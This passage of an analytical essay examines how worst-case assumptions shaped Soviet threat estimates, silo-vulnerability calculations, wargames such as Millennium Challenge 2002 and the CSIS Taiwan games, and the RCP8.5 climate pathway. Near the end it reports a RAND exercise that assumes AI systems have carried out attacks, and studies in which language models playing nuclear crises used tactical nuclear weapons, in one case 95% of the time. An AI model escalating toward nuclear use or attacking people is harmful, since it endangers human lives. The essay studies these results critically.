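From 1963 to 1968, by contrast, the projections were too low. Analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted "a satisfactory deterrent" and that a few hundred well-protected missiles would be enough. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted a deterrent and had chosen to build more than 1,000 missiles. Even the Air Force, in its dissent from the 1964 estimate, expected no more than 900 Soviet missiles.

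Analysts had also underestimated some Soviet forces during the missile gap. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to build 250 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe but not America, and it built 709. They had expected about 700 medium bombers, and by 1960 there were more than twice as many. Their worst case was an attack on the United States, so they were not pessimistic about the forces facing Europe, which Soviet planners considered at least as important. Needham and Schroeder made a similar omission when they assumed an intruder on every communication path but no dishonest users.

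The low estimates contributed to the next alarm, because the Soviet force outgrew one projection after another and critics accused the CIA of complacency. In 1976 the agency gave an outside panel, known as Team B, the same data as its own analysts and asked for an alternative estimate. Team B predicted that the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. The panel also considered it ominous that nobody had found evidence of a Soviet method for detecting submarines without using sound. An analyst who treats missing evidence as a sign of a hidden programme can never find a reason to lower the estimate. Steven Rosen, a political scientist who commented on Garthoff's chapter, agreed that Team B got some things wrong but thought it had usefully forced analysts to face the possibility that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons differently from Americans.

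Every year from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest number of Soviet warheads that analysts considered likely in the official projections was higher than the real one. In 1982 CIA analysts worked out why. The forecast for each weapon was reasonable on its own, but the Soviet Union would have needed an enormous increase in spending to build them all. Nobody could tell which programmes it would cut, so analysts kept all of them in the total. If 17 programmes each had a 70% chance of going ahead as planned, an analyst would be right to expect any one of them, but on average only about 12 would go ahead. If the programmes were independent, the chance of all 17 going ahead would be about 0.2%. By 1986 the CIA's analysts had a method that used thousands of simulations to produce a more realistic total. The head of the agency's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the problem in that year's estimate,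 but the estimate went out without it.

### Did the insurance raise the risk?

Garthoff's main objection is that analysts treated the Soviet threat as fixed, when it was partly a reaction to U.S. actions, including those prompted by the analysts' own estimates. Building extra missiles as a precaution may frighten a rival and increase the threat, whereas insuring a house against lightning does not make lightning more likely.

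Suppose a country faces a 1% chance of an attack that would do 1,000 units of damage, and can remove that risk by spending 2 units on missiles. The missiles prevent an expected loss of 10 units, for a net gain of 8. If they also alarm the rival enough to add a 1% chance of an equally damaging war by mistake, the benefit disappears and the country has wasted its 2 units. In this example, the missiles are worth buying only if they raise the risk of war by mistake by less than 0.8 percentage points, whereas the insurance argument assumes they don't raise it at all.

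Some evidence of how the Soviet side reacted comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials as the Cold War ended. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the results in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Virtually all the interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Soviet officers had seen from satellite photographs that American missile silos were close together and poorly protected, and inferred that the missiles were meant for a first strike. Soviet leaders wanted more ICBMs because they thought the United States was trying to stay ahead. One general recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembled when he had to press a button during a 1972 exercise, and asked whether it was definitely only an exercise.

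These fears were dangerous because both countries prepared to pre-empt, or strike first when the enemy seemed about to attack. The US war plan included such an option. Soviet commanders sought one in the 1960s, and it remained available until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Each side could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. According to Garthoff, Soviet intelligence began an unparalleled alert for a surprise nuclear attack in 1981 and maintained it for much of the decade.

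The interviews give less support to the idea that American missiles determined how many the Soviet Union built. Several interviewees blamed the defence industry, which delivered more weapons than the armed services asked for and resisted cuts because they would cause unemployment. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded. The interviewees were also recalling events many years later, and the officers among them had a reason to blame the industrialists.

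Using the papers of a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, Podvig (2008) concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the Soviet build-up came mainly from the inertia of the country's military industry. Around 1970, Soviet planners decided to have 6,200–6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and then stay at that level. US analysts expected constant growth, and in 1981–82 they predicted about 10,000 by 1988. James Schlesinger, a RAND strategist who later became defence secretary, had already called the theory that each side simply matched the other "half-baked". The Strategy Bridge adds that the Soviet Union kept building after American forces levelled off in the late 1960s.

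But only the number of American missiles and bombers had levelled off. The United States was fitting several warheads to each missile, and by 1980 it had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. A Soviet planner who counted warheads would not have seen American restraint. American insurance therefore probably affected Soviet fears more than it affected Soviet missile numbers. Garthoff's objection still matters, because fear could lead to war in a crisis even if it had not led either side to build more missiles.

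### The case for prudence

In 1962 US intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected that it would, and he was right. The case shows the risk of settling on the most likely answer. If the United States had relied on the low ICBM projections of the 1960s to decide how many missiles it needed, it could also have been left with too few, because submarines and silos take years to build.

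McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, gave the official argument that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". The United States had to be able to absorb a full surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. He did not think the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to disarm the United States, but said the question was in a sense irrelevant because American forces would be able to retaliate either way. This is a bounding case of the kind Hodges describes. If enough weapons survive the heaviest plausible attack, enough will survive a lighter one, so planners don't have to decide how likely either is.

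The test also gave McNamara a reason to stop building. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 656 missiles on 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of those would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he rejected the more ambitious goal of keeping American deaths very low under the heaviest possible attack, however the Soviet Union responded, because he thought that goal would be very expensive and probably impossible to achieve.

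Worst-case planning depended heavily on what counted as plausible. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* refers to the worst conditions that "can be reasonably postulated", and someone who wanted a larger force could always postulate slightly worse ones.

### The first-strike calculation

By the late 1970s, the main worry was that Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman silos in a surprise attack. Officials could use games of nuclear crisis to explore what leaders might do, but the fate of the silos looked like a matter of arithmetic. Let k be the chance that one warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at. If the attacker aims two warheads at each of N silos, and the warheads succeed or fail independently, the expected number of surviving silos is

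N × (1 − k)²

Of 1,000 silos, about 78 survive if k is 0.72 and about 336 survive if k is 0.42. Reducing each warhead's chance of destroying its silo by less than half leaves more than four times as many silos.

The value of k depends mostly on accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius c of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads land. If the misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped way and a warhead destroys any silo within a distance R, the chance that it lands close enough is

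1 − 2^(−(R/c)²)

Suppose R is 400 metres and 85% of the missiles work. If c is also 400 metres, half of the working warheads land close enough, and k is about 0.42. If c is 245 metres, about 84% do, and k is about 0.72.

These two values of c are close to the figures in the real dispute. US intelligence believed the newest Soviet missiles of the late 1970s had an accuracy of 220–280 metres. Soviet records that Podvig found give 350–430 metres, and one series of flight tests showed about 400. In 1981, US intelligence estimated two warheads per silo could destroy 75–80% of the Minuteman force, rising to about 90% by the middle of the decade. Podvig calculates that ten years later, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, its missiles had barely reached the capability described in the 1981 estimate. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) estimates that Soviet missiles could have destroyed no more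 than about 20% of the silos at any time in the 1970s.

Historians disagree about where the error came from. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* holds that Team B's worst-case figures skewed the CIA's later estimates. Garthoff thinks that Team B had little influence and that analysts misjudged Soviet missile tests in 1977 and 1978, perhaps partly to make up for having underestimated Soviet accuracy earlier. Podvig's model was also simple, and it matched the official results when he entered the official figures for accuracy and explosive power, so the error did not come from the simplicity of the calculation.

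The formula's simplifications did more to mislead people. It assumes that the two warheads aimed at a silo fail independently, but a guidance error could affect every missile of the same type. If the two warheads always succeeded or failed together, a k of 0.72 would leave 280 silos rather than 78. Soviet engineers could not rule out such errors by testing, because their test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres and American bases were 8,000–9,000 kilometres away. The formula also ignores fratricide, in which the first explosion destroys or deflects the second warhead, and assumes that the United States would not launch its missiles while the attack was on its way.

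The largest omission was everything outside the silos. American submarines and bombers, with help from the surviving ICBMs, could still have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy by value. A Soviet leader would have had to attack despite that risk, relying on a plan that nobody could rehearse. Silos are easy to model because they don't move and engineers can estimate their strength, but a leader's willingness to gamble is much harder to model. Bankes's warning about looking for a lost coin only under the lamp applies to modeling only the silos.

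According to Bunn and Tsipis, "simplified calculations" of this kind gave rise to the "window of vulnerability", an idea that dominated American strategic thinking for some years. In August 1980, The New York Review of Books reported, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, introduced a statement about the land-based missiles with the words "For planning purposes, therefore, we must assume". Brown was stating an assumption rather than a forecast, but that distinction was easy to lose in a political debate about whether the country was in danger. In 1983 a presidential commission pointed out that the United States had three kinds of nuclear force so that it could lose one and still retaliate.

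Critics had objected to this style of analysis long before. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), the mathematician and game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that strategists had no sound basis for the probabilities and values they assigned to a nuclear war, since two nuclear powers had never fought one. In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green accused deterrence theorists of presenting political judgements as technical findings. The silo calculation is open to Green's charge because, although engineers could argue about k, the claim that Soviet leaders might risk such an attack was a political judgement that the formula did not support.

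Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in McNamara's systems analysis office, defended quantitative analysis in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). Officials have to decide how many missiles to buy anyway, and a written calculation lets other people find and challenge the assumptions. Their defense did not extend to worst-case estimates. They argued that NATO had made itself look hopelessly outnumbered in Europe by counting 175 Soviet divisions as equal to its own, and so had seen little point in strengthening its conventional forces. Garthoff's figures support them. Analysts had assumed that Soviet divisions were at 70% of full strength on average, but the real figure was about half that, so the 175 divisions had the manpower of about 61 full ones rather than 122. The overestimate discouraged NATO from taking a precaution that would have made it less dependent on nuclear weapons.

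### The "tyranny of scenario plausibility"

When the Soviet Union collapsed, American planners lost the opponent they had built their worst cases around. In a 1992 report for the Joint Staff, James Winnefeld of RAND urged them to escape the "tyranny of scenario plausibility" and consider scenarios that had no plausible storyline leading from current events, because the real world is unpredictable. RAND analysts studied wars over Ukraine and the Baltic states, civil wars in Russia and Algeria, several wars with China, and contention with Germany.

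In *Dueling with Uncertainty*, Conetta and Knight (1998) called the supporters of this approach "uncertainty hawks". Conetta and Knight accepted that planners could learn from improbable scenarios, for example to identify warning signs or define limits, but objected to using the same scenarios to decide how large the armed forces should be. If planners have to prepare for every danger with a probability above zero, no force is large enough. They suspected that this open-ended requirement suited a Pentagon that had lost its main enemy and wanted to keep most of its budget.

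One of Conetta and Knight's targets was the Pentagon's 1997 defence review, which used a set of "wild card" scenarios. The review called each one improbable but put the chance of at least one happening at better than even. Both claims could be true, as with Shlegeris's list of unlikely disasters. Conetta and Knight replied that the United States would have to prepare for all of them, because nobody knows in advance which one will happen. They made a similar argument about the policy of preparing to fight two major regional wars at nearly the same time. The capacity for a second war might cost $50 billion a year, or $3 trillion over 60 years, and the country might need it only once. They thought this would be worth paying if a delay in fighting the second war meant catastrophe, as it might have in the Cold War, but not for the regional wars the Pentagon had in mind.

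At least one scenario on RAND's list has since become much less far-fetched. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the United States supplied weapons but did not send troops to fight. Planners who had studied such a war in the 1990s had not wasted their time. This supports Winnefeld's advice about what to study, but it does not show that the United States should have bought forces for every war on the list.

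The cost of preparing for a set of wild cards depends on how much the preparations overlap. If transport aircraft would be useful in eight scenarios out of ten, planners can justify buying them without thinking that any one of the eight is likely. A weapon that is useful in only one scenario is harder to justify, because its supporters have to show that this war is probable enough, or would be bad enough, to make the weapon worth buying.

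## What do wargames select for, and what can their results support?

Unlike the silo calculation, wargames include people making decisions while an opponent works against them. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study by the research centre CNA and the US Naval War College, defines a wargame as a model of warfare that uses no actual forces and in which the players' decisions affect what happens next. American wargamers call the friendly side Blue, the enemy Red and the umpires White.

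A game usually starts with a sponsor, such as a military command that wants to explore a new way of fighting. Designers turn the sponsor's question into objectives, write a scenario, recruit players and supply the data, models and rules that the umpires use to decide what each move achieves. Analysts then explain what happened. All of these people have to leave things out, and their choices limit what the result can support. Weuve and colleagues take a game apart and list the ways in which each element can fail:

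| Element | What someone has to choose | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The question for the game to answer | The sponsor has already settled on the outcome, so a player who tries to win breaks the game |
| Scenario | The opening situation and the players' goals | A goal such as "don't start a global war" goes unstated, and players ignore it |
| Data and models | What each weapon can do | Umpires trust a model outside the conditions it was built for |
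| Rules | Which moves players can make, and when | The rules don't cover a situation that comes up |
| Players | Who makes the decisions | A junior officer plays the president and concentrates on tactics |
| Umpires | Which results stand | They override a result and keep no record |
| Analysis | Which events to report | Analysts announce that the game "validated the concept" |

Some of these failures are hard to spot from a finished report. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, whose essay appears in the same study, recalls a student game in which Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff found that the computer model made Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effective at night. A programmer had chosen that figure before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came into use, and nobody had changed it. In another game, a naval officer learned to keep his radars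 off until the computer switched from two-minute turns to 30-second ones, because the switch meant that missiles were on their way. His tactic would be no use on a ship, since it relied on how the program handled turns.

Weuve and colleagues say that a wargame produces "issues raised, not lessons learned". They want analysts to treat it as a piece of history and ask why the players chose as they did and what might have happened otherwise. A single game can reveal a move that nobody had considered, but it can't show how often the move would work. Elizabeth Bartels of RAND, in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), tells sponsors that a wargame is not the best approach if they want a number. She adds that many designers are contractors who need to please their clients.

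Starr (2001), in *Good Games*, warned that many sponsors had drawn misleading conclusions from the peculiar outcome of a single game. In one of his examples, a Pentagon game about how much work American forces could take on was to use one scenario drawn at random from a list of 61. Starr recommended playing a family of scenarios instead, and disguising the later ones so that players couldn't simply reuse lessons from the earlier ones.

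### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, which combined a computer wargame with live troops. It took two years to prepare, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the aim was to assess whether a joint force could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for winning wars quickly with better information. The scenario was set in 2007, and the enemy was a rogue commander in a country on the Persian Gulf.

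Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played that commander. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs what happened from interviews with most of the senior officials. Blue sent Red an eight-point ultimatum whose last point was surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack anyway, so he decided to strike first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Blue's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in what Van Riper remembers as five or ten minutes.

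General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told the umpires to refloat the ships. Congress had required the event to include live forces, and paratroopers and Marines were waiting to practise a landing. The umpires then forbade Red to shoot at the transport aircraft or use chemical weapons, and made it place its air defences in the open. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander.

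Van Riper wrote a classified report, which the Pentagon released in part in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it (National Security Archive, *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare*, 2024). *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) describes changes that went well beyond the landing. One version of the night-time rules let Blue start a fight but not Red. When Blue could not gather enough force to attack four disputed islands, the umpires had Red surrender two of them. When Blue could not find Red's commander, the umpires scripted his location every day until a planned raid killed him. Blue also fired 117 interceptors at ballistic missiles, 67 more than the United States would have owned even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Van Riper concluded that the outcome had been fixed since at least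 31 July and that the event was useful only as training.

Kernan gave his side at a press conference that September, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. The experiment had to reach certain events to test the ideas connected with them, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere, but Kernan had no spare time and no other landing site. He denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance.

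Kernan also thought the sinking resulted partly from how the simulation was run. The live ships had to keep to peacetime lanes near the coast, and the computer moved the virtual fleet to match them, although a real fleet would have stayed over the horizon. Operators had also switched off the virtual ships' self-defence systems because they kept attacking simulated commercial traffic. These are good reasons to doubt that the same attack would have sunk a real carrier group. Van Riper's report answers a related objection, that the software had prevented one type of Blue missile from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer reassessed the battle without any hits from air-launched missiles, and this saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. But the reassessment left the fleet close to the shore, so it doesn't settle Kernan's main complaint.

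The attack is better evidence about Blue's intelligence work than about its ships. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, said at the same press conference that a new planning method called operational net assessment was supposed to give Blue's staff warning of such attacks. The organisers saw this one coming and wondered why the staff didn't, although Blue's commander had begun to suspect it. Van Riper quotes a Blue intelligence summary dated 15 July that described Red training for a near-simultaneous strike on an important American ship. Red also rehearsed with about two thirds of its aircraft the day before the attack. The virtual fleet's position does not explain why the staff missed these signs.

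In *War games must yield honest results, or we risk wartime mistakes* (The Hill), James Holmes of the Naval War College accepts the reset but not the rule changes that followed it. That distinction seems right. Umpires can refloat a fleet to see what happens in a second battle, provided they keep the result of the first. But if they make sure that Blue wins the second battle, Blue's victory is no evidence that its methods work. Joint Forces Command later conceded in its final report, quoted by Zenko, that "the end state was scripted".

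Some results did not depend on whether the enemy could act freely. Blue's commander planned the landing from an aircraft while in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders, and lost communications for only about 15 minutes. This is reasonable evidence that the equipment worked, at least without jamming. According to Zenko, officials told reporters that the event had validated all 11 major concepts. In September, Kernan was more cautious and said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. Van Riper was not a neutral judge either, since he already distrusted the new concepts and had set out to expose their weaknesses.

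### The Taiwan games

Playing a game many times with different assumptions avoids some of these problems. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), a team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, played 24 games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. The team played the base case three times and changed the assumptions in the other 21 games (Vermilion China, *CSIS Wargame Analysis*). Umpires applied written rules instead of relying on their own judgement.

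University of Navarra's *Conflict in the Strait of Taiwan* reports that the base case combined the values the designers considered most likely. It assumed, for example, that China's landing forces would be as competent as American ones were in 1944–45. Other runs used more optimistic or pessimistic assumptions, and in one version Taiwan fought alone. In the base case, a Chinese bombardment destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours, but the invaders then struggled to bring in supplies and move inland.

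In most scenarios in CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Winning cost the defenders tens of thousands of troops, along with hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) reports that the outcomes ranged from a quick Chinese defeat to a long stalemate to a Chinese victory.

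The designers decided how many runs to give each set of assumptions, so winning in "most scenarios" can't be read as a probability of winning. Suppose the defenders win 90% of the time under favourable assumptions and 50% under unfavourable ones. With 20 favourable runs and 4 unfavourable ones, they should win about 20 of the 24. With 4 favourable runs and 20 unfavourable ones, they should win about 14, though nothing about the war has changed. The runs are more useful for finding out which assumptions change the result, but even that takes several runs of each version. If two sides are evenly matched, a given side still has a one-in-eight chance of winning all three runs of a base case.

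Cancian and colleagues stress that modelling an invasion does not imply that one is inevitable or even probable. In *Report Launch―The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), CSIS explained that China's plans were unclear but that an invasion was possible and would be especially dangerous. That is a sound reason to study an invasion, but it doesn't make invasion a bounding case for every kind of attack. For example, missiles that sink landing ships don't bring fuel into a blockaded port. CSIS later ran 26 games of a Chinese blockade. Speakers at the report launch for that project described an invasion as a very risky choice for China, with a blockade somewhere between invading and seizing a few outlying islands.

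### Can a game about a war show how to prevent it?

To study how a war would be fought, CSIS assumed that China had committed itself to an invasion and that the United States had decided to intervene. If China's players could have declined to invade, there might have been no battle to study. But because the game starts from these decisions, its results can't show how likely the war is, no matter how many times it is run.

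In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (2023), RAND researcher Heath argues that these games can't show how to prevent the war. He thinks they work well for military questions, which depend mostly on facts about armed forces, but a decision to start a war also depends on the economy, allies, domestic politics and how each government sees the other. Designers usually take the world as it is and add a crisis over Taiwan. That world still contains all the reasons China and the United States are at peace, so the players are put in a war that their situation gives them little reason to fight.

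Players in the CSIS games debated whether stationing American marines on Taiwan before a war would be too provocative. The games could not settle that question because China invades in every run. The marines can help defeat the invasion but cannot provoke or prevent it. Garthoff objected to the same assumption of a fixed threat in nuclear planning.

CSIS nevertheless concluded that the United States needed to strengthen deterrence immediately. The games give this some support, since a government that expects an invasion to fail has a reason not to launch one. The strength of that reason depends on what Chinese leaders believe about their chances and how much they would sacrifice for Taiwan. The games did not cover either, so the recommendation needs other evidence as well.

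Heath would base political games on the history of great powers that went to war. Such wars usually followed years of growing hostility, drew in many allies and spread far beyond the original dispute. Drawing on this history would make the players' situation more believable, but using only those cases would leave out the crises that leaders managed to settle. Anyone who wants to know what prevents war needs to compare those crises with the wars. Heath also recommends using academic research on why wars begin, some of which makes that comparison, and he expects even the best games of this kind to be crude.

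### Nuclear restraint in Cold War games

Games can also provide evidence about the people who play them. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of crisis games that American officials and officers had played during the Cold War. He found that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The records include some of the players' reasoning, which Pauly used to compare explanations of why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, such as fear of retaliation, concern for reputation and moral objections.

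This restraint is more impressive because the designers had chosen a severe crisis as the scenario, and because people in wargames tend to act more readily than they would in reality, as League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. But the players also knew that nobody would die. Weuve and colleagues note that players often behave differently when officials from their own organisation are watching, and an officer might not want colleagues to remember him as the one who started a nuclear war. Real danger could make a leader more cautious or more reckless, so it isn't clear which way the games are biased.

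A small number of games also limits what the results can support. Suppose 20 independent games all ended without anyone using a nuclear weapon. If the true chance of nuclear use were 14% per crisis, this result would still occur about one time in 20. That risk would be alarming, so the 20 games could not establish that leaders can be relied on to avoid nuclear war. American players' restraint is also weak evidence about Soviet leaders, since Americans usually played the Soviet side as well.

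### Crisis games about advanced AI

Organisers of games about advanced AI have no past cases to copy. In Intelligence Rising, players lead governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. For *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, who helped create or run the game, drew on 43 sessions. They reported that races between developers were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial and that players often reached agreements that later came under strain.

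The designers decided beforehand that AI could transform the world within the period of the game and that rival organisations would be developing it. So a session can't show that transformative AI is close, and it is not surprising that players often race. How players respond to the race is more informative, because the designers left that open. But the people who described the patterns also ran the sessions, and players who volunteer for an AI game may be unusually worried about AI.

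RAND has run exercises in which participants play senior American officials during an AI emergency. In one, on a "robot insurgency", AI systems have already carried out attacks, and the officials must respond before they know who is behind them. As in the Taiwan games, the organisers assume the attack to study the response. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows which agency is in charge, a problem worth fixing even if this attack never happens.

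The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*, to explore how governments and companies might react to rapid progress. Players took roles such as the American president, the head of a leading AI company and the AI systems themselves. Because the organisers used what they learned in the scenario, agreement between the exercises and the scenario isn't independent confirmation. Weuve and colleagues also warn against giving people roles too far from their experience, and nobody has experience of being a superhuman AI. The player has to guess what such a system would want, and the rest of the game may depend on that guess.

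### Language models as players

Researchers increasingly replace human players with language models, which lets them run hundreds of games in a few hours. This adds the assumption that a model chooses as a leader would, or at least as the leader's AI adviser would. The political scientist Kenneth Payne found that language models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulated crises, far more often than the officials in Pauly's records did.

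League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result when they put two nuclear-armed countries, played by AI, into a crisis over a disputed border. In the first version, the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the researchers gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries still backed down, this time without any demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

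That suggests the goal may have caused the escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players also described moves in their own words, while Payne's chose from a menu. Other researchers blame the models' training data, which contains much more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how crises end peacefully. The goal, the menu and the training data could all have contributed.

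Running more games would not be enough to choose between them. With 1,000 runs, Payne's 95% would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but only as a measure of those models in that game. League and Dawson compare repeated runs to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. They also found that, in a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened beforehand. The model seemed to be repeating history rather than responding to the game, which would make it a poor guide to a crisis that has never happened.

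League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying whether players receive a goal or set their own, and whether they choose from a menu or write freely. If nuclear use varied with the goal, earlier studies would have measured their games' design more than the models' character.

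## How did an extreme emissions pathway come to be called business as usual?

In climate research, many people came to read an informative assumption called RCP8.5 as a forecast. RCP8.5 is a pathway in which greenhouse gas emissions keep rising until the end of the century. The researchers who selected it in 2007 wanted a high-emissions case for climate models to run, and warned that it was not a prediction. Over the following decade, many scientists, consultants and journalists nevertheless described it as "business as usual", the future to expect if nothing changed. In April 2026 the team that designs these pathways called emissions that high implausible, and President Trump presented this as an admission that climate projections had been wrong.

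### Why climate modellers share a few pathways

A climate model can't predict how much coal people will burn, so researchers have to supply a pathway, which is a year-by-year list of emissions or of the resulting gas concentrations. Energy modellers produce these pathways with integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy and land use together. Climate modellers then run their models with the pathways, and impact researchers use the results to study harvests, floods or health. Each run takes so much computing that modelling groups can manage only a few pathways. The groups also need to use the same pathways, so they can tell whether differences between their results come from the climate models or from the emissions.

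In September 2007, more than 130 people met in the Netherlands to plan a new set of scenarios. According to the IPCC's report on the meeting, they agreed on four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs. The number in each name refers to radiative forcing, the extra heating that human activity causes, in watts per square metre. The planners wanted an even number of pathways partly so that nobody would treat the middle one as the best estimate. They asked groups that could run only two pathways to choose the highest and the lowest.

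RCP8.5 stood near the 90th percentile for carbon dioxide emissions among published baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy. Only three of the seven candidate modelling teams had a scenario that high. The planners chose RCP8.5 for what researchers could learn from it. It updated an older scenario, which allowed comparison with earlier assessments. It also combined a large change in climate with fast population growth and slow economic growth, as impact researchers had asked. Together, these make a society especially vulnerable. The planners wrote in their report that no RCP is a "best guess", and that the percentiles show where a pathway ranks among existing scenarios and are not probabilities.

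Even a reader who ignored that warning should not have thought RCP8.5 likely, because its percentile applied only to worlds without climate policy. If there was a 30% chance that the world would go a century without such policy, and a 10% chance that it would then emit as much as RCP8.5, the overall chance of emissions that high would be 3%.

RCP8.5 describes a divided world of 12 billion people in 2100, with slow income growth, little trade in energy or technology, and modest progress in clean energy. The energy needed per unit of economic output falls by 0.5% a year, half the historical rate. After a century, an economy would still need 61% as much energy per unit of output as at the start, about two thirds more than the 37% it would need if the decline were 1% a year. As conventional oil runs short, companies turn coal into liquid fuel.

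In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster describe the pathway as one in which carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use grows fivefold by 2100. They add that this did not look far-fetched when the pathway appeared in 2011, since emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and clean energy was still expensive.

### Why a strong pathway is useful

The effects of warming are easier to detect when the warming is large. Weather varies by chance from one decade to the next, in models as in reality, and this variation can hide a small change in climate. Researchers can reduce it by repeating a run from slightly different starting conditions and averaging the results. If the change they are looking for is s, and chance typically shifts a single run by σ, then the average of n runs is off by about σ/√n. For the change to be at least twice that error, they need

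n ≥ (2σ/s)²

Halving the change therefore quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Suppose rainfall in some region increases by 2% for each degree of global warming, and chance typically shifts a 20-year average by 4%. One run is enough to detect the change at 4.7°C of warming, about what the highest pathway of the last round produces by 2100. Detecting it takes two runs at 2.9°C, five at 1.8°C, and eight at 1.5°C.

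This reason appears in the planning documents from the start. The IPCC's 2007 report explains that model runs are most informative when the climate signal is large compared with natural variability, and recommends well-separated pathways. In slides for a 2015 meeting, O'Neill, who led the design of the next round, listed "high signal/noise" among the features that other research projects would find useful.

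The published design for that round is less explicit. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project (ScenarioMIP) for CMIP6* (O'Neill, Tebaldi and colleagues, 2016) replaced RCP8.5 with its successor, SSP5-8.5. The paper says that SSP5-8.5 marks the high end of the published range and that several other projects plan to use it "to help address their scientific questions", but it doesn't say why those projects wanted such a high pathway. The team's *Response to Review Comments* (2016) explains that the projects were studying questions "that benefit from a relatively strong signal". Someone who read only the paper could easily have missed this, the best reason for including SSP5-8.5.

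A strong signal is useful for studying milder warming only if researchers can scale the results down. If rainfall increases by 9% at 4.5°C and the response is proportional, it should increase by about 3% at 1.5°C. But if a forest survives 2°C and dies at 4°C, scaling down from the hotter case would wrongly predict a partial loss at 2°C. O'Neill and colleagues held a workshop on such scaling and concluded that nobody had yet shown that scaling could reliably replace full model runs for impact studies.

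Another solution is to report results by temperature rather than by date. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on a blog run by climate scientists, explains that the last IPCC assessment averaged its models at the point where each reached 2°C, 3°C or 4°C. Only SSP5-8.5 took enough models to 3°C and 4°C. A finding about a world 4°C warmer is conditional, so it remains useful even if the world reaches 4°C later than in SSP5-8.5, or never does. It is much harder to reuse a finding about 2090 under SSP5-8.5, because the date at which it would apply depends on emissions.

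RealClimate also defends high pathways with an example from Greenland, where ice-sheet models simulated less melting than satellites had observed, even when researchers ran them with RCP8.5. On this argument, overestimating warming might compensate for models that respond to it too weakly. This is a poor reason for using RCP8.5, since nobody can know that the two errors are the same size. It would be better to correct the ice-sheet models.

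### How the label changed its meaning

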